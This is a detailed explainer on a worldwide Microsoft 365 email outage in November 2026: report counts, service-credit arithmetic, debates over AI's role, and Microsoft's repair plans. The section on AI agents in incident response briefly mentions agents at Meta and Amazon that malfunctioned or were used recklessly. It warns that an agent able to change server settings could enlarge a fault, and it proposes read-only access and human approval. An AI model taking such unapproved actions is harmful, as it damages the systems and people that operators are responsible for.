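Most published numbers come from Downdetector. The totals vary widely because outlets read them at different times and may have included different countries or services. Mawson cites more than 100,000 from Tom's Guide and more than 130,000 from Reuters, while Bloomberg's figure was about 200,000. AiSeek's summary gives a worldwide total of 7.4 million, 37 times Bloomberg's figure.

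These figures count reports to Downdetector rather than users, and many people never file a report. According to Mawson, Downdetector's South African page showed 908 reports for Microsoft 365 at 9 a.m. on Friday, fewer than the number of email users at many large companies. Employees whose IT department has already texted them about the outage have little reason to report it.

The figure of 74 countries has the same limitation. Stanciuc attributes it to Downdetector and says it counts the countries and territories from which reports arrived in the first hour. It therefore shows how quickly the trouble spread, but it isn't a final total. A country could be on the list because of a few complaints, or missing because its people were asleep.

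Complaints are better evidence of when people noticed a problem than of when it began. British complaints jumped tenfold at 17:43 UTC, a few minutes after worldwide email traffic began to collapse and shortly before Microsoft's first public post. Indian complaints surged only when the working day began there, although Indian traffic had collapsed the previous night.

According to Channel Africa, Microsoft says on its website that more than 430 million people use its 365 services. That total includes users who did not lose email. Bloomberg's 200,000 reports would be about one for every 2,150 users, and AiSeek's 7.4 million about one for every 58. Information Age refers to millions of affected accounts, which probably greatly understates the number, since Exchange Online traffic fell by 84% worldwide and stayed low through office hours in Asia. The minimum is more likely tens of millions, though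 nobody outside Microsoft can check that estimate.

### Phishing

Ubergizmo reported that security experts warned IT teams to be careful with delayed email, because criminals often exploit outages for phishing. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. The warning was general and isn't evidence that any particular attack succeeded.

An outage makes some phishing messages more believable. Suppose an accountant receives a text on Friday afternoon with a link to "restore your mailbox". On most days the accountant would ignore it, but this time the mailbox has failed and the IT department is sending real instructions by text. The link opens a copy of Microsoft's sign-in page, and the criminal collects the password the accountant enters.

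Delayed email also makes payment fraud harder to spot. An urgent payment request dated Thursday looks less odd when it arrives with hundreds of genuine messages from the same day. An accountant can check a request by phoning a number already on file, not one given in the message. Customers should never have needed to switch to a new sign-in page or bank account, because the fault was in Microsoft's gateway and they had nothing to repair.

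### What Microsoft owed its customers

In its public apology on 13 November, reproduced by Windows Central, Microsoft promised a full post-incident report but didn't mention money. Customers' usual remedy is a service credit, which reduces their bill. The credit comes from the service level agreement, the part of the contract in which Microsoft promises a minimum level of availability.

In this agreement, Microsoft has for years promised that Exchange Online will be available at least 99.9% of the time each month. If availability falls below that, the customer can claim a credit of 25% of the month's fee for the service. The credit rises to 50% if availability is below 99%, and to 100% if it is below 95%. The calculations here assume that these terms still applied in November 2026.

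An outage of 23 hours 50 minutes is 3.3% of November's 720 hours, which leaves availability of 96.7%. A customer whose users all lost email for the whole period would get a 50% service credit. The length of the outage is disputed, but this customer would get the same credit for 18 hours of downtime, which would leave availability of 97.5%.

A full refund requires more than 36 hours without service. Microsoft kept the incident open for 35 hours 55 minutes, including the monitoring after email had returned. Even if Microsoft counted all of that time as downtime, availability would be 95.01% and the customer would fall five minutes short of a full refund. Any other downtime in November would be added to the total, so another fault that month is worth including in the claim.

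The agreement measures downtime in user-minutes, the length of an incident multiplied by the number of users it affected. The formula is:

Availability = 100% × (total user-minutes − lost user-minutes) ÷ total user-minutes

A company with 1,000 users has 43.2 million user-minutes in November. If 300 of them lost email for 1,430 minutes each, the company lost 429,000 user-minutes, or just under 1% of the total.

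| Users without email, out of 1,000 | Availability for the month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.69% | 50% |
| 500 | 98.34% | 50% |
| 300 | 99.01% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.67% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.93% | None |

The company enters the 50% band at 303 affected users, or at 401 if each was without email for 18 hours instead. A company with only a few affected users could get nothing, even if those users lost an entire day.

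Counting users is harder than it looks from the formula. The usual terms define downtime for Exchange Online as time when users can't send or receive email with Outlook in a web browser. Someone whose phone app failed while webmail worked wouldn't count, and neither would the minutes when an unreliable connection worked. The customer also has to submit a claim giving the number and location of affected users, normally by the end of the following month, which would be 31 December for this outage.

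The credit is small compared with the cost of lost work. Suppose the company pays $30 a month per user for Microsoft 365 and $40 an hour for an employee's time. Half of the monthly fee is $15, but credits for a service sold as part of a suite normally apply only to that service's share of the price. If email accounts for a third of the price, the credit is $5, which is the cost of seven and a half minutes of the employee's time.

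An eight-hour day of the employee's time costs $320. Few people lost all of it, because they could still make calls, attend meetings or work on files. If the outage wasted a quarter of each employee's day, the company lost $80 per employee, or $80,000 in total, and would get back $5,000 to $15,000. That credit would cover only about 7 to 22 minutes of lost time per employee. An office in Riyadh that was closed for the whole outage could claim the same percentage as one in Hong Kong that lost all of Friday.

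An estimate of the worldwide cost would need the same information for every customer, especially the share of the day that people wasted. Multiplying 430 million users by a day's pay would count people who were off work or had other things to do. Microsoft's share price can't be used to estimate customers' losses either, because it reflects what investors expected Microsoft to lose, along with everything else that moved the shares that day. EconoTimes reports a fall of 0.4% in extended trading, which is about $15 billion at the company's $3.8 trillion value.

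The usual terms also make service credits the customer's only remedy for poor availability, so recovering the rest of the $80,000 under the contract would be difficult. Linda Morris, director of a South African company that hosts email, told Mawson that cloud providers guarantee the uptime of their infrastructure. For the company in the example, that guarantee is worth at most $15 per employee.

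## Whether AI played a part

Speculation about AI began before the outage had officially ended. At 15:02 UTC on 13 November, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) linked the failure to a wider worry that AI agents write code faster than engineers can review it. Microsoft denied any connection with AI the same day. Critics have since blamed AI in at least four ways, and Microsoft's denial addresses some of these claims better than others.

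### Microsoft's denial

Microsoft denied that the outage was related to AI in a post on X on 13 November, written in the company's name rather than an executive's. Windows Central quotes the post: "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents."

An AI system probably didn't cause the failure by doing something wrong, such as changing a setting. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, mentions similar critical incidents at Meta and Amazon after an AI agent malfunctioned or someone used one recklessly. Microsoft's automation did redirect users in the first minutes of the outage, but operators used automatic failover long before AI agents existed, so this isn't evidence that an agent was involved.

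Some of Microsoft's other tools are harder to classify. flyingpenguin's *Bad Brain*, a critical post about an earlier outage of Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, describes a service called Gandalf, which checks for unusual patterns while a change is being installed so that bad changes can be caught. If Microsoft used a tool like this for the July change, it missed the defect. Some people would call such a tool AI and others statistics, and the post on X doesn't define AI.

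Taken literally, "not related to" AI would also rule out code written with an AI assistant and extra traffic from Copilot, but Microsoft may not have meant that much. Its engineers had identified the July defect by that morning, so the company could have checked who wrote the change, but the post doesn't mention such a check. Microsoft also blamed "an earlier network capacity upgrade" in the post. Three days later, Charles Lamanna gave a different explanation, based on the July defect, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity. The two accounts may describe the same events, but the post containing the denial was a hurried summary.

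Microsoft sells AI agents and AI tools for programmers, so it had a commercial reason to play down their role. It also had good reason not to lie, because too many employees would know the truth. Microsoft's final report is consistent with the denial, since none of the three conditions it lists involves AI. The denial is therefore fairly strong evidence that no AI agent caused the outage. It is weaker evidence about who wrote the code, and it doesn't address staffing.

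### AI-written code

Tim Allen, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thinks hype about AI links the month's outages. The summary of *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) blames "massive system failures" on executives who cut staff and rely on language models to write code. Allen also thinks engineers are becoming less sharp, and admits approving code that needed a more thorough review.

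This argument is about the whole industry. Whether it applies to the July change depends on who or what wrote that change. Breck-McKye (2026) notes in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that companies like Microsoft don't reveal whether they built a broken system with AI.

The strongest reason to suspect AI is that it writes so much code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that software was writing perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories, and the share has probably grown. If it had reached half by July 2026, and AI's code is as likely as a person's to contain a hidden defect like this one, there is a 50% chance that AI wrote the faulty change. If AI's code is twice as likely to contain one, the chance is about 67%. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based mostly on the assumed share of AI code, and the outage itself adds little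 evidence.

The kind of fault also doesn't show whether AI was involved, because programmers were making mistakes with locks on large machines long before AI could write code. Microsoft's tests focused on machines with fewer cores, so they would have missed the defect whoever wrote it.

Some commentators are confident that AI wasn't involved. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, accepts Microsoft's denial and goes further than Microsoft did, saying that people had designed, written, reviewed and tested the failed systems "the old way". Woodruff mainly warns that if careful human review let this bug through, engineers who review less of what AI writes will let through more. That could be true even if a person wrote every line of the July change.

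Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney, who write a newsletter critical of AI hype, consider AI-written code a possible cause but doubt that the public would ever find out. They argue in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that a company that blamed AI's code would undermine its own case for investing in AI and laying off programmers. They are right about the incentive, but Microsoft's silence isn't evidence of a cover-up, because companies rarely publish the history of their internal code.

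The revision history of the July change could probably settle whether AI played a part. Software companies record who submitted each change, who reviewed it and what the reviewers wrote, and many AI coding tools leave a mark in the record. Microsoft could publish those facts without publishing the code. The record might not show whether a programmer had copied a few lines from a chatbot, so someone would also need to ask the programmer.

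### Job cuts and neglected maintenance

Hanna and Muldowney think staffing is a more likely explanation than AI-written code. They focus on technical debt, the problems that build up when programmers choose a quick solution over a sound one. Reducing it means rewriting old code, documenting it and testing it properly, which is slow work that rarely impresses managers. A company that cuts staff while demanding more output leaves fewer people to do that work and loses those who remember how the old systems behave. On this view, AI can contribute to an outage without writing any code, because enthusiasm for AI encourages the cuts.

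Landymore connects this to Microsoft, which has laid off or forced out thousands of workers in the past year and offered buyouts to 60,000 more, over a quarter of those remaining. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) places the responsibility on directors who misjudge the return on spending.

Several details of the outage fit this explanation. Microsoft had not properly tested the July change on its largest machines, its bulkheads didn't contain the failure, and its recovery tools couldn't handle the loss of most of the gateway. Work on all three is easy to postpone because nobody notices it's missing until something breaks. Nadella conceded the point about testing to CNBC on 18 November: "Of course, we should have done the testing before." Landymore also cites an internal memo, first reported by Reuters, which describes engineers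 struggling because the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across tracking systems.

These weaknesses could have caused an outage this bad without any job cuts, and some may be much older than the cuts. Breck-McKye quotes a former Microsoft engineer who wrote in March that the company had rushed Azure to market under competitive pressure and then relied on "quick fixes" instead of redesigning it. Azure went on sale in 2010. If that engineer is right, Microsoft was accumulating technical debt long before its current spending on AI, although the engineer was criticizing Azure, not the email gateway.

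Companywide job figures are also a poor guide to what happened on one team. An offer to 60,000 people doesn't mean 60,000 left, and most of them will have had nothing to do with the gateway. A team of 20 might cope better with losing five recent recruits than with losing the one engineer who understood the bulkheads.

Testing the claim would require much more specific information from Microsoft. The most useful facts would be how many experienced people left the gateway and testing teams before July, and when Microsoft last checked that the bulkheads worked. It would also help to know whether engineers had asked for larger test machines and been refused. If the tests had used small machines since well before the cuts, the cuts could hardly explain that choice.

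### Traffic from AI tools

Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT all read email from Exchange Online, and one question can trigger several searches. The July defect caused problems only under heavy load, so growth in this traffic could have left the gateway with less capacity for other traffic.

Raj Rajarajan, who heads a cybersecurity institute at City St George's, University of London, made a general version of this argument to the Associated Press. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), he predicts more incidents "of this nature" as AI spreads, because much of today's infrastructure wasn't designed for the computing demands of large AI services. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*, about an earlier failure, quotes a similar warning from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. That warning is mainly about power and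 cooling, which are not part of Microsoft's explanation of the November outage.

The invented gateway from the earlier sections shows how AI traffic could matter. With 14 of its 100 servers out and Teams traffic added, ten more failures at the peak would overload the rest. Suppose AI tools made up 3% of the peak load in July and their traffic doubled by November while everything else stayed the same. The remaining servers would then have to carry 113 normal shares instead of 110, and seven more failures would overload them. AI would have made the collapse somewhat more likely, but it would have added less than a third as much load as Teams did.

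There is no public evidence of such growth. Microsoft's engineers found that overall traffic hadn't risen during the collapse, and the gateway had been handling a similar peak every working day. Neither fact rules out a slow increase since July, which would be hard to see day to day. But Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the extra load Microsoft identified came from Teams.

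This claim would be the easiest to check. Requests to Microsoft Graph normally identify the program that sent them, so Microsoft could compare the number of requests from AI tools in July with the number on 12 November.

### The rush to patch flaws found by AI

A patch is a software update that repairs a flaw. Operators normally test a patch before installing it widely, because it can break something else. Delay is dangerous if the patch closes a security hole, because criminals can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the hole and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to do this.

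AI adds to the pressure on operators by finding more flaws. On 21 October, according to Breck-McKye, the security firm Wiz announced that it had used AI to find a way to run any code on websites built with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of sites. Engineers took some sites offline while they rushed to install the fix. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

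At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella said a repair for an important bank system used to get a week of testing, but now goes straight into use because attackers exploit flaws as soon as they appear. Three critical patches for open-source software had come out that day. Nadella expects more outages as a result, but said Microsoft's own outage had no direct link to rushed repairs, according to Constantin's *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (2026). He said the cause was "a latent bug that was there".

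Others have used the patching race to explain past outages. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, calls it the real story behind several of them. Some headlines make it hard to tell a forecast from an explanation. Mathis's title, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026), assumes that AI drove the existing ones. The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) makes only a prediction, which could come true even if AI played no part in the failure on 12 November.

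For Microsoft, the patching claim depends largely on why the company made the July change. If the change closed a security hole that AI had found, the patching race would have played a part in the outage. Microsoft told customers that the change repaired an earlier problem with the gateway servers. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the company didn't say what the repair was meant to achieve, and that a press contact had nothing to add when they asked. So the claim remains untested for this outage.

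Microsoft's handling of the July change suggests that it wasn't an emergency. Microsoft tested the change, though mostly on the wrong machines, and took several weeks to install it. Nadella's example, by contrast, was a patch that skips its week of testing.

Patching could also have contributed to the outage by reducing capacity. Microsoft's final report attributes the loss of nearly 14% of the gateway to planned maintenance, and operators often take servers out of service to install patches. Microsoft publishes its main security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, which in November 2026 was the 10th, two days before the outage. The timing is consistent with patching, but also with many other kinds of maintenance, and Microsoft had first blamed an unrelated issue. To settle the matter, Microsoft would need to explain the purpose of both the July change and the November maintenance.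 If either was for security, it would also need to explain who or what had found the flaw and how quickly engineers had to act.

### The other outages that week

Much of the patching claim's appeal comes from other outages around the same time. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe seven outages in less than a week, though they date Microsoft's to 11 November, one day too early.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
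|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Microsoft | Email and other services failed worldwide | Latent defect in the July change |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No flights could take off in the United States for more than four hours | Fault in the FAA's network |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Departing flights were delayed | System outage |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | Software bug |
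| 17 Nov | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare were disrupted | Internal update |
| 17 Nov | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | Technical issue |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information went offline | Maintenance; patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft, United, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott also said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. The Associated Press later reported a breach of an unclassified CIA system. A person familiar with the breach said it was a cyberattack, but nobody has connected it to the other failures.

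The NSA outage is the best evidence that patching caused any of these outages. The agency said only that its network had gone down "during scheduled routine maintenance". On Fox News, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patches that followed October's PHP alert, after which he said some systems did "not come back up" properly. Both statements could be true if the agency installed the patches during maintenance it had already scheduled, though "routine" makes the work sound less urgent than Clayton did. Since AI helped find the PHP flaws, this is a plausible case of AI leading indirectly to an outage.

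Banks may have had similar trouble. According to Constantin, banks and the NSA reportedly blamed rushed patches for that week's outages. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug, which a patch could have introduced. The FAA's case looks different, because officials eventually blamed a newly installed fibre-optic cable, according to Hanna and Muldowney. Microsoft's defect had been on its servers since the summer, months before the PHP alert. Patching might therefore be a common cause of some of the seven failures, but it can't explain all of them.

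The clustering itself is also weaker evidence than it looks. Large organisations have outages all the time, and even unrelated ones sometimes fall close together. If they happen independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of at least seven in any given week is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5! + λ⁶/6!)

The answer depends heavily on the average.

| Average number of outages a week (invented) | Chance of seven or more in a given week | How often that would happen |
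|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | About once in 230 years |
| 2 | 0.45% | About once in four years |
| 3 | 3.4% | Nearly twice a year |
| 4 | 11% | About six times a year |

The true average depends on what counts as an outage. Failures as large as Microsoft's or the FAA's are rare, and two within two days was unusual. But trouble signing in to Marriott's website wouldn't normally make international news. After the first two failures, journalists were looking for more and added smaller ones to their lists. Woodruff's list also has seven organisations but includes the business-software company Workday, while Allen adds Wells Fargo and the passenger railway Amtrak. By a standard loose enough to include all of these, an ordinary week might easily have three or four outages.

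Breck-McKye finds the recent failures "uncannily *similar*" even though they have no known immediate cause in common. News coverage can also create this impression, because faults that engineers contain within a few minutes rarely make the news. People mostly hear about failures that spread and were hard to fix, and these would seem similar even if they had nothing else in common.

A bad week could still mean that outages are becoming more common. In the table, a rise in the average from two outages a week to three makes a week like this one about seven times as likely. But hurried patching, job cuts and growing complexity could each raise the average, and we can't tell from a single week which of them did. Counting every outage above a fixed size for several years would be more informative, because we could see whether outages increased after AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers.

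## Microsoft's repair plan and its earlier outages

On 20 November 2026, the day Microsoft published its final report, Jason Henderson told staff in a memo that the outage had affected customers more severely than any earlier incident in the history of Exchange Online. Henderson is president of M365 Core, the division responsible for Microsoft 365's underlying services. In the same memo, he described the company's response as a "Code Red". Reuters reviewed this memo and several others, and Claims Journal published the Reuters story as *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026).

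### The Code Red memos

Microsoft reserves the Code Red label for crises. Henderson told staff that the label made the repairs "the highest priority work for our team", and planned to check progress daily with the leaders of the relevant engineering group.

Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that in practice a company that declares a code red freezes unrelated projects and puts every available team on the problem (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). George Gerchow of Bedrock Data, another outside expert interviewed for the article, thought the hard part would be keeping engineers on the work a few months later. The name has no connection with the Code Red worm, a malicious program that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001.

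Amanda Silver, the vice president who oversees M365 Core, described the response to the outage in a memo on 23 November. Engineers worked in a "fog of war" and exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats. They struggled to keep track of possible causes and decisions already made because the diagnostic data was scattered across several internal tracking systems.

If the engineers sent all those messages during the outage's official 1,430 minutes, they sent one about every eight seconds. Reading them all at ten seconds each would have taken more than 30 hours, so nobody could have followed the whole discussion, and an important clue could easily have stayed in one chat. Suppose one group noticed that the failing servers were mostly those with many cores, while another knew that a July change had affected how cores share data. The engineers would have needed both facts to identify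 the defect.

Gerchow told Castro that this kind of confusion turns a bug that should take hours to fix into a full day of downtime. Confusion probably contributed to the delay, but the timing of the recovery shows that better coordination alone would not have been enough.

### The one-hour target

Microsoft now aims to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. The November outage took almost 24 hours to resolve and can be divided into three stages based on the known times.

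| Stage of the November outage | Length | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert to the finding that servers were dropping out | 3 h | Diagnostic data in one place, AI agents |
| From that finding to the start of installing the fix | 12 h | The same, and a quicker way to reverse old changes |
| From the start of installation to the official end | 8 h 50 min | Faster installation, control of the load during recovery |

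Even if engineers had found the defect and written the fix instantly, the outage would have lasted nearly nine hours. To meet the target in a similar failure, Microsoft would have to restore service before repairing the underlying fault, for example by turning away some traffic.

Microsoft also wants to install urgent repairs faster. In another memo earlier in November, Henderson wrote that a recent urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's servers. For the most serious security problems, the goal is to go from detection to safe worldwide installation in an hour. "Needless to say, we aren't here yet", Henderson added. Meeting that goal would require installing fixes at least 120 times as fast as in that example.

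Installing a fix quickly conflicts with the usual precaution of releasing changes in stages. If Microsoft installs a fix on a tenth of its servers every six minutes, a fault that takes half an hour to appear will already be on half of them. Slow installation doesn't guarantee safety, since the July change spread over several weeks and its defect still escaped notice. But a one-hour limit would leave much less time to catch the faults that staged releases normally reveal.

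### "Ten years' worth of acceptable failures"

Silver's memo also quotes Charles Lamanna, who estimated at a review meeting that the faulty component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". This most likely means that the outage used up all the downtime Microsoft would accept from that component in ten years. Castro interprets it as a decade of earlier failures that had stayed within acceptable limits, which would be more worrying because the component would have been failing regularly for years.

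Engineers often call the amount of downtime they will accept an error budget. If A is the target for availability, written as a fraction, the budget for a 365-day year is:

Acceptable downtime = (1 − A) × 525,600 minutes

If 1,430 minutes of total loss equal ten years of allowed downtime, one year allows 143 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the implied availability target is 1 − 143/525,600, or about 99.97%. The table shows how the result changes with other targets.

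| Availability target | Acceptable downtime in a year | Years of budget in a 1,430-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 h 46 min | 2.7 |
| 99.95% | 4 h 23 min | 5.4 |
| 99.97% | 2 h 38 min | 9.1 |
| 99.99% | 53 min | 27 |

The official 1,430 minutes include periods of partial service, so they overstate the loss. By Kentik's figures, traffic fell 84% for 17 hours 45 minutes, which is equivalent to about 895 minutes of total loss. That implies a target of about 99.98%, so the choice of measure makes little difference.

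Either target is plausible for a single component. An email request passes through several parts of Microsoft's network, and the failure of any one can stop it. If there are four such parts that fail independently, and each is available 99.97% of the time, all four are available at once only about 99.88% of the time. That is below the 99.9% in customers' contracts, so a gateway needs a stricter target than the service as a whole. This supports the first interpretation of Lamanna's phrase, though Microsoft hasn't published the target.

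A yearly downtime budget is also a poor measure of how much harm an outage does. Short interruptions adding up to 143 minutes a year would be a nuisance for most offices, but losing ten years' worth in one day left hospitals and banks without email for a whole shift.

The one-hour target would fit within this budget if worldwide failures were rare, since two one-hour failures a year add up to 120 minutes. But a single one-hour failure would breach the contractual promise for that month, because 99.9% uptime allows only 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

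### What the repairs cover

The next steps in Microsoft's final report run into 2027, and some have no date yet, according to 365Fanatic. One step is to improve automated notices by the end of 2026, according to Slashdot, which reports that Microsoft told customers its first notification arrived about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began. Earlier notice could have saved administrators from searching for a fault in their own networks, though it wouldn't have kept any email running.

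The other dates are plans that Microsoft has not committed to meeting. The final report opens with a legal notice, standard in such documents, that it "should not be interpreted to be a commitment" by Microsoft. Microsoft keeps the newest version of the report in the admin centre, where administrators can check for changes.

Silver's memo sets out five areas of engineering work. Claims Journal names three: load shedding, geographic traffic partitioning and faster recovery. Castro notes that the other two haven't been identified, so some of the gaps in this table may be smaller than they look.

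| Fault in November | Work named in the memos or by Slashdot | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed the defect on large machines | None | Similar defects in later changes |
| Microsoft overestimated its spare capacity | Load shedding, indirectly | The wrong estimate |
| Overload spread between regions | Geographic traffic partitioning | The outage in the region that fails first |
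| Exchange Online had no other gateway large enough | None | Dependence on one gateway |
| Restarted servers stalled again | Load shedding, faster recovery | Old changes that are hard to reverse |
| Engineers had no shared view of the problem | AI agents | Mistakes in the agents' own analysis |
| Customers heard late | Better automated notices by the end of 2026 | The outage itself |

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that a server can finish the rest. It would probably have helped most in November, because it works even when nobody knows why the servers are failing. In the invented gateway from the earlier sections, 20 working servers faced a night-time load of 60 normal shares but could handle only about 1.43 each, or 28.6 in total. If the gateway had refused the excess with little processing, it could have answered 48% of requests instead of collapsing. With 68% more attempts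 from waiting devices, that would have fallen to 28%.

Load shedding would also have made recovery simpler. Each restarted server would have added another 1.43 shares, so engineers could have returned machines one at a time instead of having to bring back dozens together.

The work on partitions addresses the main reason an American problem spread worldwide. But the partitions Microsoft already had on 12 November failed, and redesigned ones could fail too unless engineers regularly overload one region in a controlled test and check that the others are unaffected. Such tests risk causing a small outage, which may be why companies put them off.

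Better testing of new software would take relatively few resources. Satya Nadella has conceded that Microsoft should have tested the July change properly. Loading one large server until it slowed down might have been enough to reveal the defect.

Microsoft could measure spare capacity in a similar way. During a quiet hour, engineers could gradually send more of the live traffic to one server and note when its performance began to drop. Before November, this test would probably have shown the operators how small their margin was. They would need to repeat it after major updates, because a change like July's can suddenly lower the limit.

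Adding another route for Exchange Online would be the most expensive gap to close. Load shedding would have helped in November because the servers still worked at a lower load, but it wouldn't help if a defect crashed every gateway server regardless of load. In that case, only a separate gateway, built differently enough not to share the defect, would keep email available. An emergency route for a few customers chosen in advance would cost less.

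The final report also described problems with security tools, which none of the named areas of work addresses directly. Defender normally removes a delivered message if it later identifies the message as harmful. Slashdot reports that this was slower during the outage because updated threat information was unavailable. When Microsoft's link checker failed, some people who clicked a link in an email were offered "Skip verification". Blocking every link would have been safer but would have stopped people from opening legitimate ones. A more reliable gateway should make both problems rarer, but Microsoft still has to decide how its security tools should behave when they lose their connections.

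Microsoft extended the period for retrying email delivery from 24 to 48 hours during the outage, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026). It found no permanently lost business messages. The failures it acknowledged involved delayed messages to consumer mailboxes unused for more than 30 days, and the senders received notices. Some headlines had suggested broader losses.

### AI agents in incident response

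Microsoft plans to have AI agents help engineers diagnose problems from data about the health of its systems. An agent here is software built on a language model that can search for information and use other programs to complete a task.

The 11,000 messages are a good argument for the plan. An agent could read all 11 chats as engineers wrote in them, search the separate tracking systems and keep one list of possible causes with the evidence for each. It could do this at any hour and give engineers who join late a short summary.

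Suppose engineers have 20 possible causes and need 45 minutes to test each one. If they test them one at a time in a random order, they need almost eight hours on average to find the right one, and 15 hours if it comes last. With an agent that reliably placed the right cause among the first three, they would need at most two and a quarter hours.

But a confident wrong answer from an agent could make the search longer. Teams traffic had moved to the faulty gateway only 15 hours before the outage, while the July change was months old. An agent that gave more weight to recent events might have ranked the Teams move as the most likely cause, and engineers might have spent hours on it. Engineers could have made the same mistake without an agent, but an agent adds the risk that all 11 groups accept its answer, when separate groups would at least have explored different ideas.

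Landymore objects that agents have been involved in serious incidents at Meta and Amazon, and questions whether they can make up for the thousands of workers Microsoft has lost. How relevant those incidents are depends on what Microsoft lets its agents do. An agent that can only read health data can mislead an engineer, but one that can also change settings could turn a small fault into a large one within seconds. The memos describe agents that help with diagnosis, which suggests the more limited role. But Microsoft may be tempted to expand that role, because a one-hour target leaves little time for people to approve each step.

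Diagnostic agents also need to keep working during the outage they are investigating. Silver oversees both M365 Core and Work IQ, a Microsoft product that gives AI agents information about a company's work. If the new agents reached engineers' messages and documents the same way Copilot does, another Exchange Online failure could cut them off from some of their evidence. Keeping the agents and their data on systems separate from Exchange Online would avoid this.

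Claims Journal mentions no safeguards for the agents. Sensible ones would include read-only access, a link to the original data for each conclusion, and a person's approval before anything changes on a server. Microsoft could also test an agent by giving it the records of past incidents, without the final reports, and seeing how quickly it finds the cause. Less publicised failures would suit this test better than the November outage, because an agent might already have learned the cause of that outage from news coverage.

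Since Microsoft sells AI agents, evidence from such tests would be more persuasive than the announcement.

### Three earlier outages

Microsoft 365 had several large outages in the year before November. Three of them show how different the causes can be.

On 29 October 2025, a faulty settings change disrupted Azure Front Door, a service that receives internet traffic for Microsoft's products and other companies' websites. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to staff and students, calls the change "inadvertent". The disruption to Microsoft 365 lasted from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025).

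On 22 January 2026, part of Microsoft's infrastructure in North America stopped processing traffic properly. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* reports that engineers spent hours rebalancing traffic. The outage began at 18:55 UTC and ended at 04:45 the next morning, according to Microsoft's *MO1221364* (2026).

The outage of 11 June 2026 was much shorter. Microsoft's *MO1387691* (2026) attributes it to a recent software release and puts it at 20:00 to 21:56 UTC. Engineers ended it by rolling back the change.

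| Outage | Trigger | Spread | Length | Effect on Copilot | What Microsoft promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct 2025 | Faulty Azure settings change | Microsoft and customer services that used Azure Front Door | 8 h 20 min | Unclear | To find out why the change caused harm and prevent similar ones |
| 22 Jan 2026 | North American infrastructure not processing traffic properly | Email, files, meetings and security tools | 9 h 50 min | Unclear, but answers that needed email were probably affected | To review load limits and its response to incidents |
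| 11 June 2026 | Recent software release | Potentially any user or administrator | 1 h 56 min | Copilot in Teams kept working | To find out why the release failed and prevent a repeat |

In June, Microsoft suggested that people use Copilot in Teams until it finished the repair, which implies that Copilot had trouble elsewhere. Whether people can use Copilot can therefore depend on where they open it, as well as on whether the assistant itself is running.

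The October outage most resembles November's in where it happened. Both faults were in servers that receive traffic, so people couldn't reach services that were otherwise working. In October, according to Boston University's notice, engineers also reloaded settings and rebalanced traffic slowly to avoid overloading returning services. Microsoft therefore had recent experience of the danger of restoring everything at once, yet a year later the recovery tools for the Exchange Online gateway couldn't handle a widespread failure. Azure Front Door and the gateway are different systems, so the gateway's engineers may never have learned from the October outage.

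In June, engineers caught the bad change early enough to go back to the previous version, which was no longer practical in November. The June repair still took almost twice as long as the new one-hour target.

The current plan wouldn't have helped equally in all three cases. Load shedding might have shortened the January outage. But a faulty setting or release can break servers that have plenty of spare capacity, and keeping traffic within regions doesn't help if Microsoft installs the same mistake in every region. To contain those failures, the company needs to separate both its releases and its traffic by region, which is another reason to be careful about installing urgent fixes worldwide in an hour.

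### Whether January's problems returned

Reduced capacity and unbalanced load were the reported causes of the January outage, and both appeared again in November. In January, some of the North American infrastructure was handling less than its share of the load. Microsoft was still reporting "residual imbalances" about five hours after the outage began, according to CRN. In November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and the Teams failover had moved extra traffic onto the gateway that also carried email.

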